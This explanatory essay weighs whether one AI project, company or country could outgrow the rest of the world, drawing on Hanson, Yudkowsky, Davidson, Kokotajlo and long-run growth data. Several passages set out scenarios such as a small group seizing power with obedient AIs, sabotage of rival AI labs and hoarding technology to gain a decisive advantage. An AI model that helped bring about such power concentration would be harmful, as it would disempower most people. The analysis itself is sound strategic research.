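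The 1% figure is for a disaster, which requires much more than local growth. For one AI to outgrow the world economy, it has to improve enormously, do so across many tasks and stay ahead of other AIs. It could do all that while obeying its owners perfectly. If each of the three conditions has a 50% chance, as in Hanson's illustration, the chance of all three is about one in eight. I would not read much into that number either, but accepting 1% for disaster does not commit anyone to a similar figure for one firm or country outgrowing the rest.

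### How the 2008 predictions have fared

Some of the predictions in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 posts can now be checked. Yudkowsky argued that improvements would stay local because AI designs varied so much. He said that one AI could not use another's code, and that even two AIs of the same design would in effect form their concepts in different languages. Hanson replied that most technologies start out in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on one, after which people share parts and standards.

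Hanson was right about designs. Nearly all large language models are now variants of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help with text, speech and images.

People who have since judged the debate disagree about whether AIs can share what they have learned. Developers can sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, but this generally works only if both models started from the same partly trained network. They can also train one model on another's answers. But they still train most new models from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

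Yudkowsky also underestimated how much hardware AI would need. He guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a human's, so a few people with the right insight might have overtaken the world from a basement. Progress has required vast amounts of computing power. This makes a project easier to notice and more dependent on its suppliers, as Hanson would expect. It also means that few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier, and a small number of leading projects is one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local takeoff.

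Some of Hanson's judgments were also far off. He thought well of Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a computer by hand, which language models have since far surpassed. He also thought the first human-level AIs were slightly more likely than not to be brain emulations, scanned human brains running as software. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, which probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. Hanson's case for shared growth doesn't require emulations, but it does require that rivals can keep copying the leader once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Neither his nor Yudkowsky's 2008 predictions have yet been tested under those conditions.

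## The view that it depends on size and on keeping knowledge in

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, takes Hanson's point about copying seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter. In his Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of world output by growing, without attacking anyone. He tentatively answers that the United States or China probably could, if it got above half of world output and worked hard to stop others from copying its technology. He calls the essay speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

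### How a lead widens

The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and that ratio will hold as long as both grow at the same steady rate. If growth becomes superexponential, the lead can widen, because when two countries are on the same accelerating path, the bigger one is further along it and so grows faster.

Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbola:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, the larger one initially grows at 1% a year and the smaller one at 0.5%.

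| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 50 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 to 1 | 99% |

In the equation, the larger economy becomes infinite in year 100, so in reality something would have to slow its growth before then. The smaller economy follows the same path 100 years later. That delay stays constant, but the larger economy grows by more and more during it.

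With more realistic numbers, the delay is shorter. Davidson considers a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's, which puts it about 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both countries eventually double their output every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. The arithmetic is the same as for Bostrom's lags between projects, except that the lead comes from being bigger rather than from starting earlier.

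Growth might become superexponential after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Davidson uses the term to mean AI that can do both the mental and the physical work that people do. Today a country can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, and they would produce more output to invest in still more workers.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* states the condition for this more exactly. It writes output as

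Y = AK^β

where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of capital (including AI workers), and β measures how strongly output responds to more capital. Research raises A, but each further improvement is harder to find. If λ measures how strongly progress responds to research spending and φ measures how fast ideas get harder to find, growth is superexponential whenever λ/φ + β is greater than 1. An estimate for the US economy puts λ/φ at about 0.32, so any β above 0.68 is enough. If doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1 and the economy passes easily. The paper nevertheless gives only about even odds that widespread automation will lead to explosive growth this century, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much at all.

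### Why half of world output matters

The two economies in the table don't trade. If countries do trade, Davidson says, their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and, as the larger economy, would pull ahead. He also doubts that the US could negotiate a larger share, because without a deal its share would shrink until it was insignificant. A country with more than half of world output could refuse to trade and still outgrow the rest, so it could also insist on terms that preserve its lead.

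A country might pass half of world output because of its lead in AI. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. China, starting from 1 to 4, would produce two-thirds. Several countries could also form a bloc, and Davidson says that the US and its allies already have more than half of world output.

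His figures for the US, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5% of world output, which is only just a majority. These shares are at market exchange rates, which show what a country can buy abroad. A bloc that stops trading with outsiders has to live on what it can make, and the IMF's price-corrected measure is a better guide to that. On that measure, all the advanced economies together have only about three-eighths of world output.

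Davidson acknowledges that the threshold also assumes every country gets AGI at the same time and grows along the same curve. A leader with better technology would have a larger k and could start with less than half of world output. A country with one quarter of world output would need a k three times as large to grow as fast as a bloc with the other three-quarters.

Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would take a long time to work out how to build them. Davidson answers that the loss from ending trade might be temporary. If the leader suddenly stopped trading, every country's output might fall to a third, but the leader would still have more than half of what was left. If its output was doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon make up what it had lost.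 The leader could also end its dependence on other countries gradually, without its output ever having to fall.

This works if everyone loses about equally. A leader with 60% of world output produces 1.5 times as much as the rest of the world combined. If its output fell to a third of its earlier level and theirs fell to half, the two would be equal. So a leader that needed its suppliers somewhat more than they needed it could lose its majority by cutting them off.

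### Selling technology or hoarding it

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers could copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He thinks preventing this might be extremely hard. Spies and hackers are difficult to keep out, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. Even announcing a new kind of AI can help competitors by showing them which approach works.

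The leader's own companies make the problem worse. Suppose an American company sells an advanced robot to a German one. Both benefit, and US output rises. But German engineers learn something about building robots, which reduces the future US share of world output, and neither company has any reason to care about that. For the US to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid many sales that make Americans richer, or charge foreigners for what they learn as well as for the product.

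These sales would be very profitable because AI is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling workers in a German factory how to use their existing machines to build robots. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed for German customers, the German manufacturers might get most of the gains instead. Competition within the leading country would therefore help the rest of the world keep up.

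Davidson names two groups that might try to block diffusion anyway. A small group could seize power in the US, use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy, and ban any trade that helped foreigners catch up. Or the US and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips, which he considers the most likely route. A bloc led by China could do the same to them.

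But the bloc is a poor counterexample to Hanson, because his claim is about *small* parts of the world. A bloc that starts with half of world output could at most double its share, and its success would be weak evidence about the prospects of a single laboratory.

### Breakaways, and the resources of space

Davidson also considers whether a bloc would fall apart. If a hundred people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could band together and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who saw this coming might prefer that nobody form a bloc at all.

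He replies that some people would take the risk, and that AI might allow the members to make binding promises to each other. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc might share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within it could use to justify leaving. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop one half from breaking away from the other. But the bloc that Davidson thinks most likely to try is an alliance, which has no common government, so it would have to rely mainly on its ideology.

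Davidson's other argument for lasting dominance doesn't need superexponential growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that got into space first could claim most of the rest and have far more energy than all other countries combined. He isn't sure this would work for a country that wasn't already dominant, because other countries might insist on shares in proportion to their output. A country with 60% of world output would then get only 60% of the new resources.

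Even dividing the solar system's resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because it is ahead in technology. Eventually it will reach the limits of what technology can do, and its rivals will catch up. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, its rivals will together have only a ninth as many resources as it does.

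### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but still finds the idea "surprisingly plausible". A company that automated AI research first might turn a brief lead into a monopoly by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable regulation or sabotaging its rivals. AI would be doing far more mental work than people, so the company would then control nearly all the mental work in the world. A company is also easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse to sell anything that helped others catch up.

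It would still have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else. Davidson puts the world's stock of factories, machines and other productive capital at about $400 trillion, which is far too much to buy. The company would have to start with a smaller amount and use it to build more. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months left before a rival matches its AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

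$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

and would have overtaken the rest of the world.

When he wrote the essay, he expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He and Rose Hadshar, a colleague at Forethought, had been studying what they call an industrial explosion, in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast episode from January 2026, he and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss three phases of such an explosion, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week.

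In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) of Coefficient Giving arrives at about a year by a different method. He uses US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. From these he calculates the maximum rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all workers and producers reinvested all their output. He assumes that nobody invents anything except the AI and robots needed to replace people.

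*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the full version of his calculation, tests how much the details matter. With plants operating as they do now, output doubles every 1.2 years. If robots cost ten times as much as he expects and AI needs ten times as much computing power, it doubles every 2.1 years. Worse ore, the replacement of fossil fuels and factory construction time also slow growth, but none of them stops it. Consumption matters more. With plants staffed around the clock and all these factors included, output doubles every 1.2 years if producers reinvest everything, but every 2.2 years under one plausible assumption about consumption.

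| Time for capital to double | Basis | Time for $1 trillion to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | What the company needs for a nine-month lead | 8.6 months |
| 9 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, every plant running without any downtime | 6.5 years |
| 1 year | Forethought, soon after AGI | 8.6 years |
| 2.2 years | *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with consumption | 19 years |

The last column assumes that capital in the rest of the world doesn't grow, which favours the company. Even so, the company would need to keep its monopoly for most of a decade at any doubling time based on existing production methods. These doubling times also apply to an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build more.

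Davidson later added a note saying that he had considered capital's doubling time from too early a point. He now thinks the relevant measure is how fast capital can double after AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, since rivals with equally good AI could catch up from then on. By that point the company would have much better AI than when it first reached AGI, and would have had more time to experiment with robots. This made him think the company's success more plausible, though he would still bet against it on economic grounds.

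Doubling times might also shorten as the company learned. A reader of the essay pointed out that capital could start by doubling every 2.4 months and still double nine times in nine months if the pace doubled after every three doublings. But 2.4 months is about a fifth of the initial doubling time that Davidson and Binder estimate.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that a small lead could become decisive, thinks Davidson expects too much diffusion. When the essay came out, he replied that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it was far enough ahead in AI and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought a lead of years would certainly be enough, and a lead of months might be.

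Kokotajlo argues that people would still copy at human speed, however fast the leader was moving. Foreign engineers would need months or years to buy a new product, work out how it was made and set up a factory. If the leader was progressing a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month delay would equal about fifty years of ordinary progress. He also expects fewer leaks, because AIs would do the secret work and rivals would have no human employees to recruit. In his 2019 post for AI Impacts, he noted that England's laws had failed to keep its new industrial techniques at home, and said that an entire economy leaks far more than an AI project does.

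Davidson answered that if AI made invention a hundred times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since someone copying a product can study the finished version. It turned out that Kokotajlo was imagining one country with superhuman AI and engineers elsewhere without it, while Davidson assumed that German firms could buy American AI or use slightly worse Chinese AI.

Kokotajlo replied that AI even six months behind would be hopelessly slow while the leader's was improving so fast. Davidson largely accepted this. He estimated that six months could correspond to a millionfold difference in effective computing power, equivalent to a thousand times as many researchers who also thought four times faster and were much smarter. But he thought software improvement would eventually slow, and Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If most of the new factories were still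 unbuilt, Germany would have time to catch up.

So they came to disagree mainly about how much industry the leader could build before it lost its lead in software. Kokotajlo expected the two processes to overlap, and gave the example of Israel reaching superhuman AI six months before the United States. Israel produces roughly half a percent of world output. If it had the same share of the world's physical capital, it would need between seven and eight doublings to own half, even if nobody else built anything. Its capital would have to double about every three and a half weeks to get there in six months. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether capital would double even every three months that early. Although a small country would still be short of factories, automation would free it from its shortage of workers, and Binder argues that such a state could have more military power than much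 more populous ones.

Davidson also doubted that the leader could do without other companies. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-best AI project instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, steal its data or outbid it for parts. Davidson thought that replacing ASML would still take many months, because years of its suppliers' work went into its factories. He was more impressed by the idea that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI projects, since ASML would then have nobody else to wait for. But a country that did this would no longer be taking the peaceful route that his essay examined.

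Kokotajlo had earlier found a serious mistake in his own 2019 argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he says he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. He compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one car enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. The two economies in Davidson's equation behave the same way.

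If most discoveries are public, however, the lead in time shrinks. Kokotajlo compares shared progress to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. A rival that would have needed three years to find the leader's secret ideas needs less than four months if public research makes everyone ten times faster. This supports Hanson's assumption that lags shorten as growth speeds up, as long as the leader makes only a small part of the progress. Kokotajlo thought that a company with about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably still gain a decisive advantage. His argument that humans are slow to copy ideas, which he used again in reply to Davidson, doesn't depend on the mistake.

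### What the result rests on

Size alone gives a country a growing lead only if growth is superexponential. In Binder's calculation it isn't, because he holds technology fixed. Two fully automated economies with the same methods and the same rate of saving would grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their sizes would stay constant. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would make a country four times larger than an otherwise identical rival, and it would remain four times larger. A country that saved more than its rival would grow faster for as long as the difference lasted. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries, one of which reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second.

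Growth also has to be superexponential for each country separately. In the formula Y = AK^β, growth accelerates because research improves the technology A. Suppose every country can use the same technology and invests the same fraction s of its output. If β is 1, each country's capital grows at the rate s × A, whatever its size. World growth is then superexponential, but each country's share of world output stays fixed. If β is below 1, small countries grow faster than large ones and catch up. A large country pulls ahead in this model only if it keeps some of its technology to itself, because complete diffusion prevents size from giving it any advantage.

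The leader also needs room to grow. In Davidson's equation, an economy that starts twice as large as its rival reaches 99% of their combined output after growing about a hundredfold. But that equation makes the growth rate proportional to output, and the US research estimates imply a much weaker effect. With β at 1, they imply that the growth rate rises with at most about the 0.3 power of output. At that power, a leader that has grown tenfold is only 3.5 times as large as its rival, instead of 11 times, and it has to grow about 5,000-fold to reach 99%.

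That might be more than the Earth can support. Humanity now uses about one nine-thousandth as much energy as the planet receives from sunlight. If the leader started with two-thirds of world output and grew 5,000-fold without becoming more energy-efficient, it would need more than a third of that sunlight. Greater efficiency would allow more growth, but the leader could still reach the Earth's limits while its rivals produced a substantial share of world output. They could then catch up, unless the leader had already claimed the resources of space.

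## Has the world total grown exponentially?

Checking Hanson's claim that the longest exponential growth belongs to the whole world requires world figures. Most countries held no modern census before the nineteenth century, and nobody measured world output until the twentieth. Researchers have had to estimate the earlier figures, and nearly all of them started from the same book.

### One atlas behind most of the figures

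The *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, graphs the population of each country at intervals of a century or half-century. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) takes most of its world totals between 10,000 BC and 1900 from the *Atlas*. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) multiplies Kremer's populations by estimates of income per person, and Hanson fitted his growth modes to the result. De Long thought it hardly mattered whose population estimates he used, because the ones he had found were all close together except around 5000 BC, where one was eight times the others.

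When two long-run series agree, it is often because they share a source. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only one other serious attempt to estimate world output over such long periods, the database that Maddison began. Maddison also relied on the atlas. According to the economic historian Timothy Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Maddison changed only 23% of the atlas's figures for the year 1000 and 40% for 1500.

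Kremer's totals give the following growth rates for world population.

| Period | Population at start and end | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC | 1 million to 4 million | 0.0007% | 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC–AD 1 | 4 million to 170 million | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1–1600 | 170 million to 545 million | 0.073% | 950 years |
| 1600–1800 | 545 million to 900 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
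| 1800–1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 0.59% | 120 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.87% | 79 years |
| 1950–1990 | 2.5 billion to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |

These averages include long periods without growth. In Kremer's series, world population did not grow between AD 200 and 400, between 1200 and 1400, or between 1600 and 1650. These periods make up almost a third of the years from 200 to 1650. China's population fell from 115 million to 86 million in the century of the Mongol conquests, but growth in Europe, India and elsewhere kept the world total level. In the next century the Black Death struck Europe, and the world total fell from 360 million to 350 million.

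In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Open Philanthropy, 2020), David Roodman puts world product at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. The first figure is four million people times $400 each, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. By these estimates, world product grew by an average of about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% a year afterwards. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so a larger share of recent output growth has come from rising output per person.

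### Continuous acceleration or a few jumps

If growth had been exponential throughout, every row of the table would show the same rate. Hanson proposes that each era had its own steady rate, with jumps between eras. Kremer thought that growth had sped up continuously and built a model to explain why.

He writes output as Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The power α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is Ap^(α−1). Population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so it settles at the number of people that the technology can support. If technology improves by 1%, that number rises by about 1/(1 − α) per cent. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate gp, where g measures how inventive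 each person is. Combining the two gives

growth rate of population = (g/(1 − α)) × p

Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and everybody can use each idea, so the population's growth rate doubles. This gives the same hyperbola that Davidson uses for two rival economies, with population in place of output. When Kremer estimated the exponent on population in a more general version of the equation, he got 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08.

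Taken literally, the equation leads to an infinite population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already calculated, tongue in cheek, that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer attributes the slowdown since the 1960s to rising incomes, because beyond a certain point people have fewer children as they get richer.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models output instead of population. Apart from random shocks, his equation is roughly

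growth rate of world product = s × y^B

where y is world product, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows Kremer's hyperbola. Any B above 0 makes growth superexponential and eventually takes output to infinity. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

The shocks strongly affect when output explodes. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, it explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000. Actual world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Roodman estimated the constants from the same data.

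He also ran a harder test, fitting the model to only the data before each date and comparing its forecast for that date with the actual value. World product was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, values would fall above and below its forecasts at random. Roodman takes the three high values as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

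The median date at which output becomes infinite in his model is 2047. Without the shocks, output following his equation becomes infinite after 1/(B × growth rate) years. For that to happen by 2047, 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have had to be about 6.5% a year. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.6% a year.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence that growth had been accelerating in this way before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a single change at that time fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. His evidence included archaeological datasets that he believed no economist had analysed, and the most reliable of them mildly conflicted with Kremer's hypothesis. But he mainly concluded that nobody knows much about growth before modern times.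 As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had commented on a draft, replied that poor data should leave people close to their prior beliefs. He considered continuous acceleration the simpler hypothesis, since a series of modes needs more parameters. He also pointed out that growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data are better, and that three plain exponentials fit this period very badly. This is a good objection to abrupt jumps, but a weaker one to Hanson's preferred version, in which industry takes over from farming so gradually that growth would speed up for centuries anyway.

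Christiano also suggested that world growth could seem to jump when a small, fast-growing group became a large part of the total, even if nothing had suddenly changed. The jumps in the record would then come from some parts outgrowing the rest. Hanson accepts this for activities such as farming, but not for single places or firms.

### The figure for AD 1

Whether growth sped up before 1500 depends heavily on how many people were alive in AD 1. With the atlas's figure of 170 million, growth rises from 0.037% a year over the previous ten thousand years to 0.061% over the next fifteen hundred. But Kremer's appendix includes another series, by the demographer John Durand, with midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those figures, growth falls from 0.043% a year before AD 1 to 0.035% after it.

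Guinnane quotes McEvedy and Jones as saying that they chose their low figure for AD 1 because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees describes population growth. Economists who then find a rising curve in the data are partly finding the one that McEvedy and Jones assumed. Two demographers whom Guinnane cites call this "a dangerous circularity".

Many of the atlas's other early figures have no better basis. About 35% of its countries exactly double their population between AD 1 and 1000, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the numbers came from evidence. Its estimates for Burma go back to 400 BC, but the only sources available were one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from the 1870s onward. The atlas has mistakes even for England, where parish registers record births and deaths. It shows the population of England and Wales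 growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, while a later reconstruction from the registers shows a slight decline.

Guinnane's criticism, published in the *Journal of Economic History* in 2023, is aimed mainly at studies that compare countries. Errors for single countries can partly cancel out in a world total, but not if the total was chosen first. Historians also disagree about the populations of entire continents. Andrew Gelman's blog post *Flipping the Narrative in ‘Slouching Towards Utopia’* (2025) quotes the historian Sean Manning, who says that estimates for the Americas in 1492 still differ by a factor of five. Manning sees little point in estimating the world's population in 6000 BC. He prefers local records, such as those of medieval England and ancient Babylonia, where he finds cycles in which wages tended to fall as population rose.

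Comparisons of average growth over very long periods can hold despite errors of this size. If ten times as many people were alive in 10,000 BC as Kremer assumes, growth between then and AD 1 would drop to about 0.014% a year, which is still seven times the rate over the previous 190,000 years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise treats it as undisputed that growth has been much faster in the industrial era than before it. But an average can't show whether growth within the farming era was steady, accelerating or irregular.

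### Regions cut off by rising seas

Hanson's claim would have a problem even with better figures. He explains shared growth by diffusion, but before 1500 ideas could not spread across the whole world. People in the Americas could not copy Chinese inventions, and Tasmanians had no contact even with mainland Australia. The world total for this period therefore adds together regions with separate histories. By Kremer's figures, Europe, Asia and Africa had about 97% of the world's people in 1500, so their growth largely determined the total.

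Kremer tested his model on regions that had become isolated from one another. Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted, and rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. If inventions could no longer spread between these regions, the ones with the most land, and so presumably the most people to begin with, should have progressed fastest.

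| Region | Land area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set the model) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | not calculated |

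Levels of technology in 1500 followed the same order. The Old World was the most advanced. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island had died about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer says that if size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

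Tasmanians had also lost skills. Archaeologists have found bone tools there from earlier periods, but people later stopped making them. Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich used a mathematical model to argue that this happened because the population had at some point become too small to pass complex skills from one generation to the next. About 4,000 people lived there in the eighteenth century.

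Five cases are very few, though, and they differ in more than size. A larger landmass usually has more climates and more plants and animals that people can domesticate. Tasmania may even have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, which Kremer attributes to the desert that covers more than half of the mainland. That is reasonable, but land quality might then explain some of the other differences too. The population figures are also doubtful. More recent work estimates that Australia had roughly 770,000 to 1.1 million people at European contact, about four or five times Kremer's figure.

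The model fits only loosely, predicting less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer also has to place the Old World so far along its hyperbola that its population would become infinite in about 1573. He acknowledges that the calculation needs "heroic assumptions" and is sensitive to its starting values. The test provides some evidence that larger isolated populations progress faster, but it doesn't support any particular equation.

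It also shows how regions' shares of world population can change when knowledge doesn't spread. If people were evenly distributed over the land in 10,000 BC, as Kremer assumes, the Old World's share rose from about 65% to 97% over more than eleven thousand years. The region that outgrew the others was already the largest. This supports Davidson's argument that size gives a growing lead only while the leader keeps its knowledge to itself. Kremer says the advantage disappears if technology can spread between countries, even after a long delay. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use what the rest of the world invents.

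Isolation held small groups back. But none of these regions could learn from the others while hiding its own inventions, as Yudkowsky imagines an AI project doing, so their history is weak evidence about how such a project would fare.

### How long steady growth has lasted

The evidence for steady growth is much better after 1820, although the figures are still partly reconstructions. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, for example, uses World Bank figures from 1990 onward and extends them backwards with growth rates from the Maddison database. In *The World Economy*, Maddison estimates that world output grew at these rates:

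| Period | Growth of world output per year |
|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0% |

World product has therefore grown for about two centuries without a lasting fall, but it grew more than five times as fast in the fastest period as in the slowest. The growth rate has been roughly constant only since the early 1970s, usually averaging between 3% and 4% over a decade or more. In that time, about half a century, world product has doubled between two and three times. Manning similarly regards exponential growth as typical of a long twentieth century, not of economies in general.

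Hanson's farming mode, with a doubling about every 900 years, would be a far longer run of exponential growth if it was real. The long averages fit it, but they fit a slow acceleration or irregular bursts and setbacks equally well. So the world may well have had the longest exponential growth, but the documented part is short. A region would need only a little over fifty years of steady growth to match the documented part.

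## Do regional booms end in decline?

Hanson says that parts of the world speed up for a time and then decline. Decline can mean an absolute fall, a smaller share of the world total or slower growth. Before industry, booms often ended in absolute falls. Since about 1800, they have mostly ended in slower growth, a smaller share, or both.

### Boom and bust among Europe's first farmers

There are no censuses of prehistoric Europe, so archaeologists use radiocarbon dates to estimate how its population changed. A larger population leaves behind more charcoal, bones and seeds that a laboratory can date. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, so each measurement corresponds to a spread of possible calendar years. Adding up the spreads for thousands of samples gives a curve that should rise and fall with the number of people.

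Farming reached the Aegean by about 8,500 years ago and Britain about 6,000 years ago. Estimates based on 7,944 archaeological dates suggest that in ten of twelve regions of western Europe, population rose well above its long-run trend when farming arrived and later fell back. Archaeologists had generally assumed steady growth. In Scotland and Ireland, population fell below the trend, and only central and northern Germany show no clear boom. To test whether chance could produce such swings, archaeologists simulated 50,000 sets of dates for each region from a population growing at a constant rate. The real estimates varied more than the simulated ones in almost every region. Some of the falls were about as large as the 30–60% that historians estimate for the Black Death.

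*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (Kondor, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) finds that regional populations repeatedly boomed and then fell in absolute terms between 7000 and 3000 BC, with about 500 years from a typical peak to the next trough. The overall population still rose. The paper also simulates farming villages to see what might cause the cycles. Changes in climate alone produced swings that were too short and too small. When villages also fought over land, and some winners went on to attack their other neighbours, the swings were about the right length.

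*Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* instead links the rise and fall of whole continents' populations to the sun and the climate. The conflict model has more adjustable parameters, so its better fit doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### How far to trust the radiocarbon curves

Short-term swings in population growth average out over several thousand years. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly estimated population growth from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Over single centuries, it grew or shrank more than ten times as fast. Later it levelled off and then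 fell, which did not happen across North America as a whole.

The average is close to both the 0.037% a year in Kremer's world figures for the ten thousand years before AD 1 and the rate for Europe's early farmers. Bettinger (2016), in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, calls the comparison compelling. The similarity is hard to reconcile with Hanson's growth modes, because he estimates that hunters doubled every 230,000 years and farmers every 900. Zahid and colleagues suggest that the climate or human biology set a common rate for everyone after the last ice age, which would mean that farming did not cause growth to speed up.

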